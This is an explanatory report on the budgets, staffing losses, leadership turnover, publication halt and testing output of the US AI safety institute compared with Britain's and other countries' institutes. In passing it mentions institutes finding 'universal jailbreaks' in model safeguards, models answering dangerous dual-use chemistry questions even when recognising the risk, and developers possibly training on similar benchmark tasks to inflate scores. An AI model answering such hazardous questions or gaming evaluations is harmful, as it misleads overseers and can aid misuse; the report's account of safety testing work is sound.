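Stricter rules would make recruitment harder. If an institute barred its testers from joining any company whose models they had tested, someone finishing a two-year contract could lose access to most of the best employers in the field. Few people would accept that on a government salary without extra pay. Staff would more readily accept a narrower rule that required them to declare job talks with a company as soon as they begin and to stop testing its models from that day. This would work only if the institute had enough people for someone else to take over the test.

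## Layoffs, hiring freezes and departures at the US institute

Pay is only part of the American institute's staffing problem. In 2025 the federal government froze hiring, offered staff paid resignation, dismissed recent hires and then shut down for six weeks. In 2026 the institute lost two directors within three months, and the White House moved to control its senior staff more closely. Congress provided $10 million a year throughout, so budget changes explain very little of the staffing problem.

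### How many people work there

In November 2026, the institute's official page under its latest name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gave no staff count or director's name, so any headcount is an estimate.

The clearest official detail on the institute's staffing in 2024 is a list of its leaders. In April 2024, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. They joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, so the institute had at least seven people.

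According to Lawfare, the Biden administration also planned to hire more than 500 AI specialists across the government between September 2024 and September 2025, and reported 250 hires by October 2024. The 250 probably include people who started before September 2024, so they don't all count toward the 500. Neither number shows how many joined the institute.

By July 2026 the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That would put the American institute at about 30 people if the comparison uses Britain's figure of just over 100 technical staff, but the American number could be higher if it also counts British policy and operations staff.

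The $10 million budget would pay for at most about 49 people if the institute bought nothing else, based on the roughly $204,000 per full-time equivalent in NIST's 2027 request. The technology loan could have covered a few more.

| Date | Best available figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | At least 7 | Leaders named by the Commerce Department |
| July 2026 | About 30, or more if the British figure includes non-technical staff | Transformer |
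| Fiscal year 2026 | At most about 50 full-time equivalents | $10 million at NIST's estimated cost per person |
| Fiscal year 2027 | 34 additional posts, if Congress funds them | NIST's budget request |

A count of employees would also leave out some of the people doing the work. In December 2024 NIST had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Basu's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). The institute also uses guest researchers, and NIST's open call for AI experts, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, offers guest research as well as federal jobs.

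### The director's exit and the hiring freeze

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about a year after her appointment and 16 days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, where she gave no reason and called the institute's future "bright", according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). Senior officials often leave when the presidency changes party, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already arranged to join a non-profit. Money is unlikely to explain either departure.

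Trump had frozen federal civilian hiring on 20 January, his first day in office. Agencies could not fill vacancies or create posts, except in areas such as national security and public safety. In February he also ordered agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left. He extended the freeze until mid-October, then replaced it with a system in which committees of senior officials approve new hires.

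A hiring freeze harms a new organization more than an established one. Both lose the few per cent of staff who leave in a normal year, but an organization still filling its first posts also loses all its planned growth. The US institute's testing for cyber and biological threats gave it a case for a national security exception, but it is unknown whether it asked for one.

### Why probation matters more in a new body

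New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year but two for some types of appointment. During that time an agency can dismiss them with little notice, and they have few rights of appeal. An administration that wants to cut staff quickly therefore has a reason to start with probationary employees, whatever their work is.

The US institute received its first appropriation in March 2024, so anyone it hired from outside government with that money was still in their first year of service in February 2025, when the dismissals were being prepared. Only people who had transferred from other federal jobs or come on loan from a university were likely to be outside that group. By comparison, an agency that replaces 6 per cent of its staff each year has about 6 per cent in their first year at any time.

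Axios (2025) reported on 20 February that most of the institute's staff were on probation, and that nobody yet knew whether the administration was targeting the institute because of its work or because its people were the easiest to dismiss. Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit a week earlier that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, which made it plausible that the institute's work was the reason. But agencies across the government were also dismissing probationary staff, many of whom had no connection to AI.

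### What was planned and what happened

On 19 February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15 per cent of its employees, and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) concluded the next day that the institute was "effectively done for". Both described planned cuts, and those NIST made on 3 March were much smaller.

| | Reported plan, 19 February 2025 | Carried out, 3 March 2025 |
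|---|---|---|
| NIST as a whole | 497 people | 73 people |
| Semiconductor programme (CHIPS) | 57 per cent of incentives staff and 67 per cent of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 people | No figure |
| AI Safety Institute | Expected to lose most of its staff | No figure; no technical staff among the 73 |

Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) report the same March total and the same number from the semiconductor programme. The remaining 31 people came from the rest of NIST, so the institute could have lost at most 31 that day. It probably lost far fewer, because it was a small part of NIST and none of the 73 was a technical employee.

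The plan still did some harm, because staff spent about two weeks expecting to lose their jobs and AI specialists can find other work quickly. Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios that cutting the AI safety or CHIPS staff "would be a mistake" because the administration would need the same technical people to carry out even a different policy. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that losing these staff would weaken American leadership in AI. Neither was neutral, since Secreto had served under Biden and Carson's group had campaigned for the institute.

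Courts then partly reversed the dismissals. A federal judge in California had already ruled that the government's personnel agency lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people, but his ruling did not cover the Commerce Department. On 13 March Judge James Bredar in Maryland ordered 18 agencies, including Commerce, to temporarily reinstate their dismissed probationary staff. The order covered NIST, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025).

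Bredar reasoned that the government had presented the dismissals as a response to poor performance when they were mass layoffs. Under layoff rules, agencies have to notify the states in advance if they cut at least 50 people in one area. The 18 agencies had fired 24,813 probationary staff and offered to reinstate 15,499 of them as a direct result of the order, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*.

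According to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025), the Commerce Department placed its reinstated staff on paid administrative leave on 17 March, so they could not do their jobs. After an appeals court ruled for the administration on 9 April, the department restored the original dismissals at NOAA, its weather and ocean agency, Douglas and Volcovici of Reuters reported. The department's acting general counsel had signed both sets of letters, so NIST's 73 probably lost their jobs again in the same way, but the Reuters report covers only NOAA.

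### Resignation offers and the shutdown

On 28 January 2025, a week before Kelly left, the government's personnel agency emailed almost all federal employees an offer to stop working and keep their pay and benefits until 30 September if they agreed to resign. About 75,000 people accepted before the offer closed in mid-February, and several agencies repeated it in the spring.

It is unknown how many of the people who accepted the offer worked at the institute. The offer was most attractive to people with good job prospects, and AI researchers had better prospects than most federal employees. Staff on probation had another reason to accept, since eight months of pay was better than sudden dismissal. But people who had joined the institute a few months earlier had often turned down higher salaries to do so, and many may have wanted to stay.

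Someone who accepted the offer in February 2025 could stay on the payroll for more than seven months without working. Headcounts and pay totals for that year may therefore include people who had in practice already left.

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget for the new fiscal year. In a shutdown, agencies send home staff whose work the law does not treat as essential, and pay them afterwards. The 43 days cost the institute at most about $1.2 million of its annual budget, assuming all staff and contract work stopped.

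NIST may have been able to avoid some of the shutdown's effects. An agency can sometimes keep working in a shutdown by using money left over from earlier years, and NIST still had $12.8 million of its 2025 AI budget uncommitted, more than ten times what the institute needed for those 43 days. It is not known whether NIST used any of it to keep the institute open, how many institute staff it sent home, or which tests, if any, it delayed.

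### Two directors in three months

Andrew Kane, the institute's chief of staff, presented its work at a NIST meeting in March 2026, according to NIST (2026). In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as the new director, but he held the post for less than a week.

Accounts of what happened differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out on Thursday. Officials objected to his having worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the department itself chose Chris Fall instead.

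In both versions, the administration selected Burns and replaced him within days. The versions differ on whether he had formally started and on who made the decision, and Commerce had an interest in presenting the reversal as its own. Neither version cites money or Burns's ability as a reason. The decision could discourage other applicants, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose staff have the experience the institute needs.

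Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason and that the White House had left the institute out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Nothing links that omission to his departure.

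A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But when the department appointed him, it said he brought "the scientific leadership needed" for the United States to lead in evaluating frontier models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. That statement does not suggest a three-month stay. Arvind Raman, who became head of NIST on 30 June, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates by the time Fall resigned. The department was therefore looking for a successor before the news broke, which gives the official's account some support.

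Raman became acting director of the institute while continuing to run NIST, which has roughly 100 times as many staff. In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had not named one 16 weeks later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November.

Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after his appointment, and the institute had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. Leadership turnover is therefore a poor guide to researcher turnover, for which there are no figures.

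### Moving senior staff to the White House

The plan to have three senior officials report to the White House became public on 12 October 2026, when the website The Information reported it without naming the officials. According to CNA, they were to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier, in about April, when Fall replaced Burns. A letter of 26 June from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, fits that account, because he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios although the institute belonged to the Commerce Department. He was asking about reports that the institute had orders to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

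By early November the arrangement was in place at least informally. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still worked at the institute, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The Information had described a move, while the former officials described informal reporting, so it is unclear whether anyone had changed workplace or employer.

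Agencies often lend staff to the White House and keep paying them, an arrangement called a detail. If the institute lent three people this way, its payroll and headcount would not change, but it would have fewer people to do its own work. Their absence would matter more at the institute, which named only seven leaders in 2024, than across NIST as a whole.

The White House justified the plan by citing coordination problems with Commerce. An official told The Information that these problems showed the need to bring the institute's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Some supporters add that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

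The hope of more money is the weaker part of the case. The administration had already asked Congress for about $27 million for 2027 before the plan became public, and Congress still has to approve that sum. White House backing might help in negotiations with appropriators, but it could also make some Democrats less willing to fund a body they no longer regard as independent.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise the institute's decisions and that officials could change or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these roles. The halt to publication in June makes the worry reasonable, although the institute was formally under NIST at the time. Either NIST's position inside Commerce had not protected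 the institute, or the two White House officials were already directing it.

Congress has been considering moving the institute. The House bill that would establish it in law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into an agency of its own. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed the energy, defence or state departments, because Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing products for danger. A president would find it harder to change a placement chosen by Congress than an informal reporting line.

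The reporting line changed again within weeks. Cairncross lost his job in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Meanwhile, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The three officials could therefore report to Kratsios, Davies, Clayton or some combination of them. Raman remains their acting director.

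### Which losses money would have prevented

| Loss | Main cause | Would a larger budget have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's departure, February 2025 | Probably the change of government; she gave no reason | Unlikely |
| Posts left empty by the 2025 freeze | Federal workforce policy | No |
| Any institute staff among NIST's 73 dismissals | Federal workforce policy | No |
| Staff who took the resignation offer | Personal choice, prompted by federal policy | Possibly a few, through better pay |
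| Working time lost in the shutdown | Late budget | No, but an on-time budget would have |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Political choice | No |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Officially a planned ending; reason not given | Unlikely |
| Three officials answering to the White House | Political choice | No |
| Specialists who never applied | Higher pay in industry | Partly |

More money earlier might have made 2025 worse. If Congress had approved the Biden administration's proposed increase for that year and the institute had started hiring in the autumn of 2024, every outside recruit would have been on probation in February 2025. The administration could then have dismissed more people, and the freeze would have blocked the posts still open.

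Kratsios wanted more resources for recruitment, which is where a larger budget would help most. But because federal salaries are capped, extra money would mainly pay for more posts, contracts and short-term appointments, and would do little to raise the institute's best offer to a senior researcher.

Filling the 34 posts in the 2027 request would expose the institute to the same risk again. If it has between 30 and 50 people now, the new recruits would make up 40 to 53 per cent of its staff, and nearly all of them would be on probation. The rules have also become stricter since the first round of dismissals. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, new federal employees lose their jobs when probation ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

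## What funding and staff shortfalls changed in the institutes' work

An institute with more money and staff should be able to test more models, publish more results and fund more research. Britain's published counts fit that expectation. The American record is harder to interpret because the US institute published two or three model evaluations a year with funding unchanged at $10 million, and the biggest interruption, in June 2026, reportedly followed an instruction from White House officials.

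### What the British and American institutes have produced

The UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025, and DSIT repeats that figure in its accounts for the year to March 2026. The figure is a running total, which averages about 15 models a year over two years of testing. Beaumont wrote that the institute tested more systems in 2025 than ever before, which fits the growth of its technical team, but he gave no yearly count.

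The link between hiring and testing is clearest in the AI Security Institute's first months. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it hired 23 researchers and began testing models before their release, according to its list of organisational news. It published its first technical results in May 2024, when its technical team had just passed 30 people.

The number of news items on the same list is a misleading measure of how much work the institute did. The list has 18 items for 2024 and nine for 2025, although the technical team was growing quickly. Many of the 2024 items were one-time announcements from a new body, such as the opening of an office, and the list leaves out most research papers.

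| Calendar year | UK: organisational news items | UK: research grants announced | US: published evaluations of named models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3, from September | None listed | Not yet operating |
| 2024 | 18 | None listed | 2, both with the UK institute |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| 2026 | 3, to 19 February | 60, with partners | 3, to 23 July, one of them with the UK institute |

The two American evaluations from 2024 covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The five since have all covered Chinese models. Those evaluated in 2025 were a group of DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and those in 2026 were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, also counts five American reports on Chinese models since January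 2025.

The US institute has continued to test American models without publishing the results, so the last column understates its work. The column also omits guidance and agreements with other agencies. NIST's list of the institute's news includes documents on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release, and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI tools.

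Seven evaluations in three years are too few to show a trend, and the budget did not change during that time. NIST's forecast is more useful. The agency expects to publish four rapid-testing reports in 2027 on the existing budget and eight with the increase it requested. The lower figure seems realistic, given the three evaluations published in the first seven months of 2026. The higher figure may be optimistic because NIST estimated it while asking for the money.

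A smaller increase would probably change less. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year the institute could do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Elsewhere, the most direct official statement about the effect of a shortage comes from Japan's Cabinet Office, which described what its institute could not do. The other bodies are hard to rank by output because that would require weighing Canada's research grants against model tests and the EU AI Office's information requests.

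The effect of the British budget cut is not yet visible. The cut began in April 2026, after the last item on the institute's news list, and the government promised an additional £120 million six months later.

### How quickly and how thoroughly they test

Chinese developers often release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The institutes can then start testing without the developer's permission, so the time they take gives some idea of their capacity.

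Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US institute finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment covered general ability, cyberattacks, resistance to attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and how readily the model answered sensitive biology questions.

The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, only a week after Moonshot released the model. They could publish that quickly partly because they tested much less. The assessment covers only cyber ability, and the overall score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, compared with a larger and more varied set for the other models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the narrow choice of tests to the way Moonshot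 hosted the model, so a larger staff would not necessarily have helped.

Even with those limits, the two institutes got a usable result from testing Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, the model completed the 32-step attack once and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

An older case suggests that approval can take longer than testing. A former official, writing in Just Security, describes seeing the US institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, after which the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. If this single account is accurate, more testers would not have brought the findings out any sooner.

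He calls the institute underfunded for its current duties and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including of Chinese models. He also wants a clear directive from the commerce secretary. Without one, a larger institute could just produce more unpublished results.

The institutes also do some of the same work. In July 2026 UK AISI published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which the American institute had assessed, and planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. Testing a model twice can expose a mistake in one set of tests, but it takes more time from specialists whom both governments struggle to hire. A joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3 saves some of that time.

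### Who gets credit from the developers

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A company may credit outside testers in the card, so these credits are a rough measure of an institute's contribution.

Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The claim about the British institute is consistent with its own record. According to Beaumont, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025 while working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests.

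One plausible reason for the difference is that the British institute had more than three times the staff. Finding a weakness in a safeguard can take skilled people many attempts, so a small team may have to choose between testing safeguards and measuring what the model can do.

But a missing credit is weak evidence that the US institute found nothing. Companies choose what to include in their cards, and an institute may ask them to leave out a finding that would help attackers. The US institute focuses on national security risks, where it has more reason to keep results private. Transformer reported that the institute had also tested the Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline.

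Money alone does not easily explain why the British institute now gets more of the credit than the American one. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release and published the results together. The American budget was $10 million then, as it is now. Since then the British team has grown to more than 100 technical staff, while the American institute has changed its name, its priorities and its director several times. Any of these changes could explain the shift.

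The institutes may differ more in political influence than in access to models. Both depend on voluntary agreements for access, and both have agreements with leading American developers. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer at the time also advised the prime minister on AI. The US institute played only a minor part when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Its director reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical abilities and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. A larger testing budget would not have given the institute a say in the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among senior figures close to the president.

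### The halt to American publication in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The US institute publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May | A notice about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappears from the Commerce Department's website |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told the institute to stop publishing model assessments |
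| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let it publish |
| 17 July | The institute publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | The British and American institutes publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna asks the commerce secretary to explain the halt |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research |
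| 24 November | The institute publishes draft guidance for comment |

The evidence that the halt began as an instruction is fairly strong. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal story, names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of the officials who told the institute to stop while the government implemented the executive order. The sources are anonymous. The White House's reply praised Cairncross and stressed that many agencies were working together, but did not address the halt.

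The institute kept evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, whereas a staff shortage would have slowed testing as well as publication. The White House also reportedly told it to take down the notice about its agreements with the three companies, and keeping that notice online required no staff.

A possible reason for the instruction is the executive order, which directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Senator Budd's office, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, and that they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and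 his allies to gain control over testing.

The two assessments in July show that the halt was not complete. Both covered Chinese models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the institute to study such models and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The halt may have exempted Chinese models, or the institute may have needed permission for each report.

The institute's published evaluations of Chinese models also seem to have changed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the latest ones no longer covered censorship and propaganda. The published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support him, since they deal with capability and security. The Kimi K3 tests were too narrow to be expected to cover censorship and propaganda, but the GLM-5.2 assessment was broad enough to include them.

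The reasons for the silence after July are less clear. The institute's director resigned on 20 July, and his replacement has also had to run NIST. An acting director with two jobs may approve reports more slowly, or may prefer to leave a disputed publication to a successor. Staff who were asked to report to the White House may also have had less time for the institute's own reports. These causes may have overlapped with the original instruction, which could still have been in force.

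Budd wrote to the White House seven weeks before Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department, though ABC News dates the questions from Congress to August. Budd, a Republican, wanted the institute to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports, removing the notice and changing directors, and gave the department until 1 September to reply.

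In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced a single document in nearly two years. She set a new deadline of 6 November (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so it does not show that officials were hiding anything about the institute in particular.

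Freedom of information requests have not filled the gap either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The office of the national cyber director then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents might show which body now decides what to publish.

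The Associated Press's statement that the institute has stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. On 24 November the institute asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra help an AI system gives someone beyond what they could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The institute's website is a poor guide to its other publications. On the same day, its page, which NIST runs, listed only the GLM-5.2 assessment as news, although the Kimi K3 assessment was newer.

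The halt affected the public much as a budget cut would have. Congress paid for the same number of staff, but companies and researchers choosing between models learned less from the staff's work. Measured by published reports, the institute's productivity would appear to fall for reasons unrelated to its funding.

### The $11 million research fund

The international network of institutes began with a joint research pledge and promises of cooperation. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the US Commerce Department announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The total combined money from several funders, including South Korea and USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

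Two months later the Trump administration took office and began to dismantle USAID, which put any unpaid part of the agency's share at risk. This differs from a legislature providing less than a government requested, because the organisation that made the promise ceased to operate.

It is unknown how much of the $11 million was delivered, because the amount each funder paid has not been established. Working it out would require each contributor's payment records. None of the money was for running the institutes, so every institute's budget would look the same even if none of it had been paid.

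### Outside money and borrowed tests

The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the British institute leads, made more progress. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 per project if all the money went to the first 60, and less if the partners kept some for later rounds.

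The project is much larger than the institute's earlier grant programme on systemic safety, the study of how AI affects society and the systems people rely on. That programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each in April 2025, a total of at most £4 million.

The £27 million combines British government money with contributions from partners, including the Canadian institute and CIFAR. The British part may already be in the £69 million that DSIT gave the institute for 2025–26, and some of the Canadian part may come from the C$50 million that Canada announced in 2024, so adding the three totals together could count the same money twice. CIFAR's own C$27 million is a separate sum.

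Outside money of this kind will mostly fund researchers at universities and other organisations, so the institute gets more research but no more people to test a model in the week before its release. The institute also needs some of its own experts to choose the projects and follow their progress.

Companies and universities can help more directly by building tests. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, agreed to work with the American institute in February 2025. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out about 20 months later, in October 2026. Experts wrote its 600 questions on chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran about 30 leading models on them. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best ones about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.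 The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

This saved the institute a great deal of specialist work. It also means that a company with customers in the AI industry helped write a test the government may use on that industry. The risk is smaller for a benchmark than for a judgment about a particular model, because other experts can check the questions and scoring.

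Checking is harder when the questions are secret, but there is a good reason to keep them secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that the models have never seen. For Kimi K3, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It costs an institute little to adopt, but a developer could train its next model on similar tasks and raise the score without making the model equally good at real attacks. Writing new private tests, and replacing them when they leak, takes a steady supply of expert time, which a small institute would have to pay for from its own budget or keep borrowing from companies.

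## Comparing budgets and headcounts across countries

In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's. In November an Associated Press story on the ABC News website put the British budget at about eight times the American one. The ratios differ because the outlets counted different things as the American institute's money. Neither institute's yearly budget had changed between the two reports.

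Comparing the British and American institutes' budgets requires an exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News, a Turkish newspaper, gave the additional £120 million in Britain's October 2026 Budget as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £66 million a year on the British institute's website is about $89 million. That is 8.9 times the $10 million Congress provided for the American institute for 2026, 8.1 times the $11 million base in the slides by Gates and Szakal, and 5.9 times the $15 million that Transformer reached by adding half of the American institute's technology loan.

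The Associated Press used the $10 million figure for the American budget, and its ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million. That matches the £60 million in DSIT's plan for 2026–27, not the £66 million on the website. The table shows the British budget as a multiple of the American one, using the figures in circulation.

| British yearly budget | $10m (appropriation) | $11m (NIST's base) | $15m (with half the loan) | $27m (2027 request) |
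|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60m (2026–27 plan) | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| £66m (website) | 8.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| £69m (2025–26, revised) | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| £100m (if the extra £120m covers three years) | 13.4 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Only some of these pairs cover the same period. The American fiscal year 2026 overlapped with half of each of two British fiscal years. The British budget for the same period is therefore half of £69 million plus half of £60 million, or £64.5 million (about $87 million). On that basis, Britain budgeted 8.7 times what Congress provided. The ratio for 2027 could be between 3 and 13, depending on whether Congress approves the American request and how soon Britain spends its extra money.

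### Years and currencies

The largest errors come from comparing a multi-year total with a one-year budget. The New York Times story that The Indian Express republished in May 2026 describes the British institute as backed by £360 million, about $480 million, and says the American one will receive about $10 million "this year". Dividing the British total by the American figure gives 48, more than five times the ratio of the two yearly budgets.

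The story does not give the years that the £360 million covers. It appeared five months before the additional £120 million was announced, so the total cannot include that money. The sums ministers had announced by then do not add up to £360 million. The first £100 million and the £240 million settlement make £340 million, or £406 million with the £66 million for 2025–26.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, lists the institute's funding as £240 million "in 2025" and its annual budget as about £66 million. The two figures cover different periods, because the £240 million starts only in April 2026.

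Currency mistakes are smaller but easy to miss. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) gives the Canadian institute's funding as "$50m" without specifying Canadian dollars. CSIS converted the C$50 million to about US$36 million, so anyone who reads OMFIF's figure as US dollars overstates the funding by about 39 per cent.

Exchange rates also change what a grant is worth in another currency, even when the grant stays the same. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* valued Singapore's S$50 million grant at US$37 million. In October 2026, AFP converted Britain's £120 million to S$205.2 million, and at the rate this implies, the unchanged Singaporean grant is worth about US$39 million.

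Purchasing-power rates, which adjust for price differences between countries, change the comparison between Britain and the United States only a little, because British prices are roughly a tenth lower. The £60 million would be worth nearly $90 million instead of about $81 million. Indian prices are roughly a quarter of American ones, so the ₹20.46 crore for AI safety in the IndiaAI Mission would be worth about $10 million instead of about $2.4 million.

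Whether market or purchasing-power exchange rates are better depends on what the institute buys. AI chips and cloud computing cost much the same everywhere, so market rates suit them. Purchasing-power rates reflect the prices of a wide range of goods and services, so they are a poor guide to the pay of AI specialists. At market rates, the British institute's top technical pay is close to the American federal limit, so these rates are the safer choice for comparing the two countries. Purchasing-power rates make more sense for India, where the institute's partners are universities that pay local salaries.

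### What counts as the institute's money

Research grants pay people outside the institute, so two bodies with the same budget can have very different capacities to test models. The AI Security Institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Even if £15 million came out of a single year's £66 million, £51 million would be left for its own work. In Canada, C$27 million of the C$50 million goes to CIFAR's research programme, which leaves C$4.6 million a year, or about US$3.3 million. Subtracting these grants raises the British institute's funding from about 12 times the Canadian institute's to at least 20 times. The remaining Canadian money also pays for projects at the National Research Council, so the gap in in-house work is probably wider.

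Costs that a parent body pays are harder to see. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that an American technical employee on a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 in total, using a ratio from NIST's accounts. Salary is therefore about 56 per cent of the cost. If an institute had thirty such employees and its host paid everything except their salaries, its published cost would be $5.9 million and its real cost $10.5 million. Japan's IPA and South Korea's ETRI may each be paying costs of this kind for the institutes they host.

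At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for about 28 American staff, close to the 30 or so that Transformer's comparison implies.

The American loan accounts for most of the difference between the Transformer and Associated Press ratios. The loan was for testing AI models and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. That is narrower than the institute's current job, but IFP also counts the loan because the work overlaps. This is reasonable in an estimate of what the institute could spend in 2026, but a loan is also a future cost. If NIST has to repay half, the loan adds a net $2.5 million a year over two years, and the British budget of £66 million is 7.1 times the American one. If NIST has to repay everything, the ratio returns to 8.9.

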